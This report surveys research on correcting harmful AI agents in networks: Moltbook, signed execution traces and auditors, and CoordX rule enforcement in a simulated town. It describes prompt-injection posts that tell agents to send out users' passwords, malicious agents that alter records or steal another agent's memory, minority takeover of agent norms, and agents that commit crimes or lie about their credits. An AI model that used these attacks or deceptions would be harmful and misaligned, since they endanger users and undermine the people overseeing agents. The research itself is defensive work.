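Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the same database, an average of 88 agents each. People could register unlimited agents with a short program. They could also pose as agents and post directly, because the site could not verify whether a poster was an agent.

Many of the registered agents did little or nothing. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analyzed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and counted about 185,000 active agents.

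In February Moltbook introduced a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people, to keep humans from posting. A human can get around it by having a model solve it. Keeping humans out is also less important than identifying the principal responsible for each agent. Someone trying to correct a harmful agent needs to know who that principal is, and whether a thousand agents that agree all have the same one. In June the site listed 206,839 agents as "human-verified", about 7% of the 2.9 million then registered. Lawmakers and researchers have since proposed broader systems for identifying agents.

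### Harmful instructions in posts

When an agent reads a post, it gives the text to its language model along with its user's instructions, and the model may mistake the post for instructions from the user. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this confusion indirect prompt injection. A post could tell agents to send their users' passwords somewhere and then repeat the message, spreading it to other agents. According to TechRadar, the security firms Vectra AI and PointGuard AI warned that Moltbook was open to such attacks. While Moltbook's database was exposed, an attacker could have inserted instructions into posts that were already popular.

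These warnings describe a weakness and are not evidence of a large outbreak. In an outbreak, the site's owner could delete the posts once somebody noticed them, but agents visit about every half hour and could read them before then. Each user could also restrict what her own agent may do. China's government imposed restrictions on a larger scale in March, when it limited the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state companies and banks.

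Model providers might notice an attack earlier than anyone else. Each agent sends the posts it reads to the provider of its model, so a provider could detect the same suspicious text arriving from thousands of customers. It would miss agents that use a competitor's model or a model running on the user's own computer. Outside researchers noticed most of the problems of early 2026, and model providers mainly helped with tools. VirusTotal's reviews of skills use Google's Gemini, and OpenAI has supplied OpenClaw with a security tool.

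### Do the agents correct one another?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, looked for signs that agents on Moltbook restrain one another. Their archive contains 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They counted how many of 38 patterns of instructing language each post contained, capping the score at ten, and found at least one pattern in 18.4% of posts. They used a second set of rules to sort the comments into four types, including corrective replies, which discourage or caution against what a post proposes.

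Posts with more instructing language drew more corrective replies. For each one-standard-deviation increase in a post's score for such language, the odds that a reply was corrective rose by 13.6% (95% confidence interval 4% to 24%). The effect is small. If 10% of replies to an average post were corrective, about 11.2% would be for a post scoring one standard deviation higher.

Manik and Wang also tested whether the first corrective reply changed anything. In 32 discussions that already contained instructing comments, the median discussion had less instructing language in the 12 hours after the reply. But discussions chosen for having a lot of such language tend to have less of it later anyway, and the confidence interval for the average change included zero. Individual agents that received a corrective reply did not write measurably differently in their next 5, 10 or 20 contributions.

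A corrective reply therefore achieves at most noticing, the first of the five steps of correction. It does not stop an agent that has already read the post and acted on it. The archive doesn't record what agents did outside the site, so it can't show whether a reply ever prevented an action. The measure also doesn't distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, so a reply that discourages agents from installing a security update counts as corrective, just like one that discourages them from sharing a password.

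The archive has 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts had no comment. Humans could post as agents, so some of the corrections may have come from people, despite the phrase "purely synthetic society" in the paper's title.

### How agents form conventions, and how a minority can overturn them

Groups of agents can also develop shared habits that nobody designed. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) demonstrated this with a simple game played by groups of language-model agents, typically 24 per group. In each round, two agents are paired at random, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. An agent sees only its own last few rounds and does not know that it belongs to a larger group. With each of the four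 models tested, the whole group came to use one name.

When the researchers asked single agents with no history to choose a name, some names were equally popular. Populations of those same agents still settled on one of these names much more often than another. Small differences in how a model responds to success or failure can add up over many rounds, even if its first choice is unbiased. A developer who tested each agent separately would have found no bias, so this is a laboratory version of emergent misbehavior, although a shared name is harmless.

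The experiment then included committed agents, which always used the same alternative to the established name. An ordinary agent that keeps meeting them loses points by using the old name and may switch. Once the committed group was large enough, the whole population adopted its name. The share required ranged from about 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was already established.

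An attacker would need about 3,700 agents to make up 2% of the active agents that De Marzo and colleagues counted on Moltbook, and about 124,000 to make up 67%. At the average number of agents per person that Wiz found, about 42 people would own 3,700, and one person with a short program could have registered them all. The experiment does not show which percentage is closer for Moltbook, where agents run on different models and read public posts instead of meeting in pairs. Agents in the game also gain from using the same name as others, while a norm such as sharing passwords has drawbacks, and a model's safety training may lead it to refuse.

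The same method could replace a harmful norm with a better one. For example, a group of users could set their agents always to refuse requests for passwords, without anyone's permission. But they would first have to notice the harmful norm, and they might not have enough agents to change it. The companies in the middle can act more directly. A model provider can retrain its model, the OpenClaw Foundation can change the instructions that come with new versions, and Meta can change which posts agents see. Each could change the behavior of a great many agents at once, but a mistake would spread just as widely. Meta could also limit how many agents one verified person may register. This would make a hostile minority harder to assemble, but it would also limit anyone trying to overturn a harmful norm.

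## An experiment in tracing blame along a chain of agents

Before anyone can block a harmful agent, they have to know which agent caused the harm. This is difficult in a delegation chain, because an agent usually can't see what happens after it passes a task on. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Laws, Lazou and colleagues planted a malicious agent in such a chain and tested whether an auditor could identify it from signed records.

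### Hop-by-hop delegation

In hop-by-hop delegation, an agent that receives a task decides which part it can do, does that part, and passes the rest to another agent along with the results so far. It chooses the next agent based on the abilities its neighbors advertise and its own memory of similar jobs. This continues until an agent decides that nothing is left to do and returns the answer to the user. A different organization may run each agent, and no agent plans the whole task. Negotiating a joint plan instead would make it harder for one agent to control the outcome but would take many more messages.

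Laws and colleagues ran teams of four agents on AgentNet, an existing system of this kind. The tasks came from HiddenBench, a test that divides the necessary facts among the agents so that none can find the answer alone. In each trial, they made one randomly chosen agent malicious. That agent could send any message, delay the task or drop it, but could not forge other agents' messages.

With some attacks, a single malicious agent spoiled every task that reached it, counting only tasks that the team solved without an attacker. Other attacks made the team read up to 7.7 times as many tokens or take up to 3.2 times as long. The malicious agent could also extract up to 94% of the relevant past tasks from another agent's memory. But the task reached the malicious agent in only 42% to 74% of runs, depending on the attack and the model.

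The teams also made mistakes when there was no attacker. Teams running gpt-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, answered 91% of the tasks correctly, and teams running Qwen3.8-27B-FP8, a smaller open-weight model, answered 38%.

### The verified execution trace

The researchers' defense is a signed record that grows as the task moves along the chain. Every user and agent has a private key for signing and a matching public key in a shared directory. The user signs the first message, which contains the task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. The agent at step i then writes this message and signs its hash:

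m_i = (ID, ts_i, i, D, A_i, A_{i+1}, Q_c, Q_r, P, H(m_{i−1}))

σ_i = Sign(H(m_i)), using the private key of A_i

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ID | The task's unique number |
| ts_i and i | The time and the step number |
| D | The user's deadline |
| A_i and A_{i+1} | The sender and the recipient |
| Q_c | The result of the work the sender has just done |
| Q_r | The work that remains |
| P | The agents the user allows |
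| H(m_{i−1}) | The hash of the previous message |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, like those in the certificate logs, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. Each agent adds its signed message to the earlier ones and sends the whole record, called the verified execution trace, to the next agent. That agent can check every signature and hash in the trace before starting work, much as a network can check each step of a route with BGP path signing. The checks add a negligible delay to a task that takes about 45 seconds.

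In a constructed example, a user wants to know what a trip will cost. Agent 1 finds a flight, agent 2 finds a hotel and agent 3 adds up the prices.

| Message | From and to | Work done | Work remaining | Hash included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_0 | User to agent 1 | None | Find a flight and a hotel, give the total | None |
| m_1 | Agent 1 to agent 2 | Flight, €210 | Find a hotel, give the total | H(m_0) |
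| m_2 | Agent 2 to agent 3 | Hotel, €290 | Add the two prices | H(m_1) |
| m_3 | Agent 3 to user | Total, €500 | None | H(m_2) |

Suppose agent 2 changes the flight price to €120 in the copy of m_1 that it forwards. Agent 3 computes the copy's hash and finds that it differs from the hash in m_2. Agent 1's signature doesn't match the altered copy either. Agent 2 could put a new hash in its own message to match the copy, but it can't produce agent 1's signature without agent 1's private key. Agent 3 therefore rejects the task before adding the false price to the total.

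The hash also prevents an agent from revising its own entry undetected. If agent 1 later signs a new version of m_1 with a price of €120, the signature is valid, but m_2 still contains the hash of the old version. An auditor who obtains both versions has proof against agent 1, because an honest agent signs only one message for each step of a task.

### Why a broken link implicates two agents

When agent 3 reports the altered record, agent 2 can reply that it forwarded the original and that agent 3 changed it. The auditor did not observe the handover and can't tell which of them is lying, so Laws and colleagues have it name both. They prove that at least one of the two must be malicious, assuming messages between honest agents arrive unchanged, because the record would have passed the check if both had been honest.

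The auditor treats a stalled task the same way. It asks every agent for the longest record that agent has seen, then names the last sender and the agent that should have received the message. It can name a single agent when that agent's own signed message contains the evidence, for example if the agent changed the user's deadline.

Over many tasks, a malicious agent should keep appearing in these pairs with different partners, while an honest one should have a clean record with most of its neighbors. Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation system could use this pattern, but did not test one.

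### What the auditor found

An agent can follow the protocol and still sign a false answer. To catch this, the auditor removes the signatures and gives a language model a summary of each step: what the agent received, what it chose to do, what it produced and what it passed on. The model then has to name the malicious agent.

The test covered 13 attacks, each on 20 tasks with five trials per task. Recall is the share of audits in which the auditor named the malicious agent, alone or in a pair. Precision gives only half credit for a pair.

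| How the auditor identified the agent | Attacks | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed check while the task was running | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| A language model's judgment afterwards | 9 | 97% | 97% |
| Both methods together | 13 | 98% | 83% |

The model took about three seconds per audit. A random guess among the four agents on a team would be right about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if not all four had taken part. The auditor was least accurate, at 83%, when the malicious agent passed a false intermediate result to the next agent.

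The four attacks in the first row all changed the user's task or the record of earlier work, so the next agent could refuse to continue. In the other nine, the audit came after the damage. A host that enforces rules before an action takes effect is a different kind of defense, and it might prevent some of that damage.

Recall depended heavily on the wording of the model's instructions. For seven of the attacks, the researchers also tried a prompt adapted from Who&When, an earlier study of failures among agents. Average recall was 64% with that prompt and 96% with their own. The older prompt is for finding the agent whose mistake led to the wrong answer, so it is poorly suited to attacks that leave the answer intact. With it, the model caught only 14% of the attempts to extract another agent's memory. In their own prompt, the researchers stated that exactly one agent is an adversary and listed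 three goals it might have. Adding short descriptions of the attacks raised recall only to 97%.

### Failures that nobody planted

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems for the original Who&When study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They defined the "decisive error" in each failure as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the responsible agent and step, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

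The best automated method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the responsible step was right in 14.2%. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell almost to zero. Results have since improved. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then looks for the error that spread. With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the right agent in 72.3% of the same failures and the right step in 52.7%. GLM-5.2 found the right agent in 62.5% when it was simply given the whole log.

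The auditor's 98% is well above these figures, probably in part because its test was easier. Without an attacker, its chains averaged about three steps, and the malicious agent was deliberately doing something harmful. Planted errors can also be unusually easy to recognize. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested a simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time. It located 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural failures, while GPT-4.1 located 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural failures. The natural failures came from a different mix of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Xu and Gao did not examine the attacks that Laws and colleagues used, but their results are a reason not to expect 98% on ordinary failures.

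Experts often disagree about which step caused an ordinary failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the steps they thought caused the failure in each of 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. For example, some experts expected the agents to search the web first, while others thought it reasonable to start by writing code.

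The answer also depends on the rule for assigning blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) proposes that when one agent makes an error and another agent responsible for catching it fails to do so, the second agent is to blame. If company D in the Lisbon booking had been responsible for confirming the user's consent, D would be to blame under this rule, even though the misunderstanding arose between B and C.

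### An auditor that has to name someone

Laws and colleagues prompt the auditor to "decide on one agent anyway" if no agent is obviously malicious. They justify this by assuming that users will request an audit only when something seems wrong. But a task can go wrong without an attacker, as 9% did even with the stronger model. The researchers did not audit any attack-free runs, so they have not measured the rate of false accusations. If the auditor follows its prompt, it will accuse an innocent agent every time it audits such a run.

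Suppose a network handles 1,000 tasks and an attacker interferes with ten of them. If 9% of the other 990 fail on their own, users will have about 99 failures to investigate. Even if the auditor is right about all ten attacks, about nine in ten of the agents it accuses will be innocent. The share of attacks is invented, but other monitors have the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that at realistic failure rates, only 6% to 25% of the runs that monitors flagged had failed. It recommends using such monitors to decide which runs a person should review first.

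An auditor could instead be allowed to blame no one. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026), another method for finding the source of failures, let the model name several agents or return an empty list. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested an auditor with this option on a simulated supply chain of six companies, each with its own agent. In 7,996 runs with no defect and no alarm, the auditor never blamed anyone. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of the defect-free runs with one model behind the agents and in 62.6% with another.

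Arslan's auditor tended to repeat the agents' accusations. In one set of runs with a real defect, when no agent had named the source, the auditor found it only 4.1% of the time. It found the source in 60.3% of the same runs when given the original documents instead of the agents' reports. Removing the agents' suspicions from their reports but keeping their observations raised accuracy to 45.2%. The same change lowered accuracy when an agent had suspected the right company.

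This matters for the verified execution trace because much of it consists of agents' own accounts of their work. A signature proves who wrote an account but not that it is true. If agent 1 in the travel example had invented the €210 flight, every check would have passed.

### What the protocol takes for granted

Every agent in the chain has to sign. The user can exclude agents that don't by leaving them off her list, but she would need to know the suitable agents in advance, which is hard when a router chooses them. Companies may also hesitate to produce evidence against themselves or to share so much information. Each agent receives the whole trace so far, so in the Lisbon booking, D's payment service could read everything the user had told A.

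The directory has to link each key to a real identity. Reid and colleagues point out that finding the agent at fault is separate from finding the principal who authorized its action, and that the second step can fail if several principals share an account. One person could register any number of agents on Moltbook, so the owner of a blamed agent could return with a new one.

The proofs also assume that malicious agents don't cooperate, though one company may run several agents in the same chain. Even a single agent with a valid key can implicate an innocent one. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an agent that behaves well until it receives a message from its chosen victim, then issues a harmful command and cites that message as the reason. All the signatures are valid, and the harm would not have happened without the victim's message. The paper's audit system therefore distinguishes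 involvement from fault, and finds an agent at fault only if it broke a rule registered beforehand and the breach made a difference to the outcome.

Finally, everyone has to trust the auditor. A user with access to a language model can run the audit herself, but the companies she accuses have little reason to accept the result. The model also reads text that the malicious agent wrote, which could contain instructions meant to mislead it. None of the 13 attacks targeted the auditor.

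### Auditing the Lisbon booking

Suppose all four companies in the Lisbon booking had used this protocol. Every cryptographic check would pass, because each company signed what it sent and nobody altered anything. But the user would have the linked record she lacked before, including B's message marked "authorized" and C's payment order. A person who compared those messages with the two companies' documentation could find the misunderstanding.

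The auditor would not look for a misunderstanding. Its prompt would tell the model that one of the four was an adversary, and the model might pick C because C bought a non-refundable room. If A then removed C from its router, B's agent could have the same misunderstanding with the next hotel service that used "authorized" the way C did.

Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm in which no single step is decisive. Better records help when a log is incomplete or the decisive step is hard to find. But when causation is diffuse, an investigator can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group.

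Du and Chen's system can express such a result. It looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm, if necessary while holding certain other messages fixed. With X for the removed messages and W for the fixed ones, each set receives a grade of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

If two agents each send a command that would have caused the harm by itself, an investigator has to remove both commands to prevent the harm, so each agent gets a grade of 1/2. In the Lisbon booking, removing any one of the messages from B, C and D would have prevented the purchase, so each of these companies would get a grade of 1. The grades don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of the damages. If none of the companies had broken a registered rule, the system would find none of them at fault. Du and Chen report that the system blamed nobody for the genuine accidents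 in their tests, while language models acting as judges always blamed someone.

The method is harder to apply to commercial AI services. To confirm a cause, the system reruns the events without the suspect message. The rerun is exact only if the models and software produce the same output every time. Hosted models generally don't, so for them the system can offer only a statistical estimate. Someone also has to register the rules in advance, and nobody had foreseen that "authorized" needed a definition.

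Records from many bookings could reveal more than an audit of one. Zhang and colleagues found that methods that often misjudged individual failures could still identify which agent caused the most failures overall. For the Lisbon problem, counting failures by pair of agents would be more useful. B and C would each have a good record with other partners but a bad one with each other, which would suggest a problem in how they communicate. Company A could count these failures without signatures or an auditor, because its router chooses the pairs, but it would need to learn from users or D which bookings ended in a dispute.

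## An experiment with a host that cheats

An audit can find the cause of a harm only after the harm has happened. If every party first checks each action against agreed rules, the parties can refuse a harmful action before it takes effect, and nobody has to trust one company to do the checking. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested this idea in a simulated town of AI agents. All three work for CoordX and were testing its technology. Two designed its protocol for shared records, and all three designed the rule system that runs on it. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered their hypotheses and methods before the main runs of each study, reported all 79 runs, and published their code and data.

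### A town where crime pays

The town is a smaller copy of Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, ran the original with several AI models. The original town had written rules against violence and theft, but nothing enforced them. Ten agents running on xAI's Grok committed about 180 crimes and were all dead within four days (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*). CoordX used only Grok, to test the worst case. Emergence AI had not released the program, so CoordX rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs, with a newer Grok model.

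In the copy, ten agents each take one turn per simulated hour, for two or three simulated days. They have 39 tools for things like moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools let an agent punch or intimidate another agent, steal its credits or set fire to a building, and each successful use of these counts as a crime. Agents spend credits to restore their energy, and an agent that has none left for ten hours dies. From the second study on, the researchers raised the rewards for crime, using pilot runs to find a level that produced at least ten crimes a day. One agent, Anchor, is instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict".

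The studies compared two ways of controlling crime. With prevention, software blocks an agent's call to a forbidden tool, so nothing happens to the victim. With deterrence, the crime takes effect, but a victim or witness can report it, and a proven report lowers the offender's "Influence", a score that affects its pay.

CoordX keeps a shared record in which every tool call is a signed entry, and each party holds a copy. A set of rules, which CoordX calls a type, determines which entries are valid, and each party's own software applies those rules. The parties can refuse an invalid action before it runs. If the rules allow an action, its signed entry remains as evidence.

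### Three studies with an honest referee

In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town and every agent depended on it. The first study had 21 runs. Without enforcement, the agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run. When they signed every action but nothing checked the entries, the average was 8.7, but runs varied too much to count this as a difference. Under strict rules, the software blocked all four crime tools and no crimes occurred. It blocked 87 attempts, 73 of them by Anchor. One of the three towns with strict rules still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

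Other runs allowed a limited number of each crime. The agents never exceeded these limits, but in one run they used up their allowance for intimidation and then started punching.

The second study compared prevention with deterrence in 26 runs. The table covers its four main conditions, with five runs each.

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
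| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, with witness evidence | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, with evidence from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers predicted that the town without enforcement would have the most crime, but both towns with punishment had more. Punishment had little chance to work, however, because agents could report a crime only at the police station, and few went there.

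In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and the share they reported rose to about a third. There were 154 crimes in the five runs with witness evidence and 118 in the five runs with evidence from the record. Agents proved 42% of their reports in the witness runs and 92% in the record runs, but this gap is mostly due to the study's design. Every correct report succeeded in the record runs, while in the witness runs the program decided at random whether a correct report succeeded, using the rates at which police in New South Wales resolve such crimes.

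Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 punishments. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour. Anchor's profile included an instruction to seek conflict, and in its reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

### Can punishment work on AI agents?

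Anchor's persistence does not show that punishment fails in general, because crime still paid. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give the usual condition for deterring a self-interested agent:

p × S ≥ gain

Here p is the probability of punishment and S is the offender's loss if punished. In the CoordX town, an agent gained 80 points of Influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported and proof certain, the expected loss was about 69 points, so even a perfectly calculating agent would have kept intimidating others. To make the crime unprofitable, agents would have had to report at least 38% of intimidations, or 78% if they relied on witness evidence.

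Punishment worked better in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' own experiment. Pairs of AI-run firms could raise their profits by dividing markets between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules, but in 5.6% when an automated regulator issued warnings, fines and suspensions. A written ban without enforcement made no reliable difference. The firms' goal was profit, which fines reduced, and the regulator was honest.

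Punishment by the agents themselves has done worse. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents trade goods while the researchers gradually added cheats. Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade, 1,209 when they could only talk, 852 with a complaints court and 685 when they could pay to punish one another. Each figure comes from a single run. In a game about contributing to a common pot, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. At some sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment.

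The kind of punishment also matters. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists alternatives to a penalty, such as taking away an agent's tools or network access. CoordX tested only a penalty. Removing Anchor's crime tools after its first proven crime would have prevented further crimes regardless of its goals.

The other nine agents may have responded to the threat. In the third study they committed 28 crimes with witness evidence and 11 with the record. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that a sanction influences behavior partly by showing onlookers what is acceptable, which would fit this result. But the agents' instructions also differed. With the record, the instructions included the statement that a reported crime "is always proven", which alone might have made the agents more careful.

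### A host that favors its own agents

The fourth study removed the honest referee. The researchers divided the agents among three organizations. A and B had three agents each, and C had Anchor and three others. In half of the 20 runs, C hosted the town's only log, checked every action and judged every report. In the other half, each organization checked a shared record with its own software. An action ran only if both organizations other than the actor's accepted it, and a report succeeded only if both organizations other than the accused agent's had found the crime.

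C was honest in half the runs of each kind. In the rest, a script made C cheat by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from its log, and having its agents falsely accuse agents of A and B every four hours.

| Five runs each | Crimes | Attempts refused | Complaints about C's crimes upheld | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts honestly | 0 | 69 | No crimes | None filed by the script |
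| C hosts and cheats | 71 | 6 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | No crimes | None filed by the script |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | No crimes | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organization. With the shared record, C's software accepted 79 crimes by its own agents, but A and B refused them all.

The main figures followed from the design, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues present them as checks that the setup worked. They wanted to learn how the agents would respond to a dishonest host, and expected the victims to stop filing useless reports or to strike back. Instead, agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none succeeded. These agents attempted about as many crimes against C's agents as they had under the honest host. The agents could have voted to remove one of C's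 agents, but none proposed it. In this town at least, the owners of A and B could not have relied on their agents to correct the host.

### What a shared record adds

An honest central host prevented crime as well as the shared record did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues argue that the other organizations still need the record because they can't tell whether a host is honest. This is a good argument, but the study did not test anything between complete trust in C and a check by every organization. For example, a host could give each organization a signed receipt for every action, much as certificate logs do for issuers. A and B could then prove that C had deleted the record of a crime, though they could not have prevented it.

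The shared record also depended on a neutral program that ran the town and applied the refusals. In an unowned network, the owner of a computer decides what happens on it. In the Lisbon booking, company D could refuse an invalid payment order. But if C misused the customer's data on its own servers, the other companies could not stop it by rejecting an entry.

Requiring every other organization's consent also lets one organization block everyone else's legitimate actions, though the script never had C try this. Designs that tolerate some disagreement have limits too. *Cambium* (2026), another system for keeping a shared record without a host, reaches agreement reliably only while fewer than a third of its participants are dishonest, so one cheat among three would be too many.

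The agents could only use the town's tools, so they could not attack the protocol or the software that applied the rules. CoordX has not yet had an outside security audit. The experiment also used only one model and had one main offender. This is a smaller problem for the results on prevention, since a refused call has no effect whatever model made it, but a serious one for the results on punishment, which mostly describe Anchor.

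### Harm that the rules would allow

CoordX's rules can check which agent called which tool and how often it had done so before. They can't detect whether a permitted message is misleading. In the original Emergence World, the town run by Anthropic's Claude had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues verified 18 cases there in which an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none, when the town's ledger showed it had some.

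If agents had to enter a balance in a separate field, a rule could compare it with the ledger, but these claims were in ordinary sentences. The researchers used a language model to find them, and it made many mistakes. In a town with several kinds of model, they could confirm deception in only 12 of the 28 messages it flagged.

The most damaging attackers in Ng and Shen's market mentioned a real trade from the public ledger, then added that the trading partner was saving its best offers for someone else. The listener could verify the trade, but had no record to check the claim about the partner's motives against. Honest agents earned 13.3% less when attackers combined these messages with a flood of fake offers than they did when attacked by simple cheats.

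*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that recognizing forbidden meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly in every case. CoordX avoids this by allowing only rules whose calculations always finish. Under this restriction, a rule can examine an entry and the earlier entries it builds on, but not a clock or another entry that someone adds at the same point (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, *CoordX Types*, 2026).

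Suppose two agents share a budget of €1,000 and each spends €600 before seeing the other's entry. Both payments are valid, and the parties discover the overspending only when they read the two entries together. The deadline in the Lisbon booking would also be hard to enforce, because some party would have to sign an entry stating that Friday had passed, and the others would have to decide whether to believe it.

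Emergent misbehavior could also pass. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. Rules can cover some combinations, but *ToolGuardian* (2026), which tests rules for agents' use of tools, found that combinations were harder to check than single actions and that the greater burden was writing and testing the rules. For the three AI routers that keep switching specialists, a rule could limit how often each one switches, but somebody would first have to recognize the cycle.

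### Who writes and changes the rules?

A shared rule could have prevented the Lisbon purchase. It might require every payment order to cite an entry in which the user herself approved that purchase. C could not have produced such an entry, so D would have refused to pay. But somebody would have had to write the rule and persuade all four companies to adopt it.

In the CoordX studies, the researchers wrote the rules and applied them to everyone. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues distinguish between making a forbidden act impossible, punishing it, and revising the rules when they fail. The studies tested the first two.

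Anyone can publish a set of rules for CoordX, and the parties to a record choose which set to use. Nobody can alter a set after publication, so a host can't quietly change the rules in its own favor, but a bad rule can't be corrected for everyone. Its author can only publish a new set and hope that others adopt it. A company with enough customers could insist on its own rules, as browser makers do with certificate issuers, and every party's software would then enforce that company's choices.

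Agents could propose and vote on rules themselves, as they did in the original Emergence World. In the Claude town, 98% of 332 votes were in favor, and the agents added 32 articles to their constitution. Near-unanimity among ten copies of one model is weak evidence that any of them examined the proposals critically. In the town with several kinds of model, the agents voted more often but agreed on much less. Hyland-Wood and colleagues leave the choice of rules to the organizations that own the agents, and do not propose a way to settle disagreements between them.

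## Laws and proposals that would give someone the power to act

CoordX's rules bind only the organizations that choose to use them. On the open internet, nobody can require an agent's owner to accept any rules. Reid and colleagues list the new institutions needed to correct harm there reliably. Engineers already know how to make most of the components, but it is harder to create organizations that enough companies will trust or that have legal authority over those companies.

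### What is missing in open environments

Agents on the open internet have no widely trusted issuer of identities. The technical standards for digital credentials are mature, and a commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents. But it has little reason to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and an agent that someone runs at home has no issuer. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might create a free service, like Let's Encrypt, to issue identities. No standards body has taken this on. Withdrawing an identity would be difficult too, because no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this works poorly for agents that run for a long time.

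*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. Someone investigating a harmful agent gives it a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, and the company that supplies the agent's model searches its records for that text. A simple phrase works almost perfectly if the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner filters or rewrites incoming text, the investigator can put the signal in the text's meaning, so that removing it also makes the agent worse at its task. The method requires the model company's help, and it can't find an agent whose model runs on the owner's computer.

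Reputation records depend on identities. Suppose a hotel service has four reviews from real customers, one favorable and three critical. If the service's owner registers 96 fake customers to praise it, 97 of its 100 reviews are favorable. A system that could link the fakes to their owner would ignore them, and the score would fall back to one in four. Language models that summarize reviews also distort the record by giving praise more weight than criticism. Reid and colleagues know of no working reputation system that solves either problem. A large marketplace could try, but a score that agents could use everywhere would require competing platforms to agree.

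A halt across platforms faces a similar obstacle, because no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through something many platforms share, such as a registry of tools. Stock exchanges already suspend trading and software registries withdraw bad releases, but each acts within its own system. If one registry restores the old version of a tool but another doesn't, agents will keep installing the bad version. The large registries, routers and payment companies could coordinate their responses, but nobody has brought them together.

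Operators would also need legal protection. An operator that halts other companies' business may have to pay for the interruption, especially if the alarm was false. A contract can protect it from claims by its own customers, but not from claims by others who lose money. A legislature could protect operators who act in good faith, but it would have to decide how much evidence they need and who reviews their decisions. Otherwise, a large company could declare an emergency to cut off a competitor. A similar concern led some country registries to ask for court orders during the Conficker campaign.

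Nobody can monitor the whole population of agents. A marketplace can map which agents deal with which on its own platform, but agents on the open internet deal with each other without a platform in between. Model providers, routers and payment companies each see part of the activity. They could pool statistics without sharing customers' messages, though Reid and colleagues describe the methods for doing this as being at an early stage. Pooling would also give competitors some view of each company's business.

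### Infrastructure outside the agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes building several of these missing pieces. It argues that training agents well is not enough, just as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons.

One proposal, "identity binding", would link an agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for a legal claim, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. A separate agent ID would label each running copy of an agent and connect it to any sub-agents it creates. Investigators could then link incidents on several platforms to one source.

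"Agent channels" would separate agents' traffic from people's. If harmful instructions began to spread among agents, a website could close its agent channel and continue to serve people. This would make a halt much less disruptive, so an operator might be willing to order one on weaker evidence.

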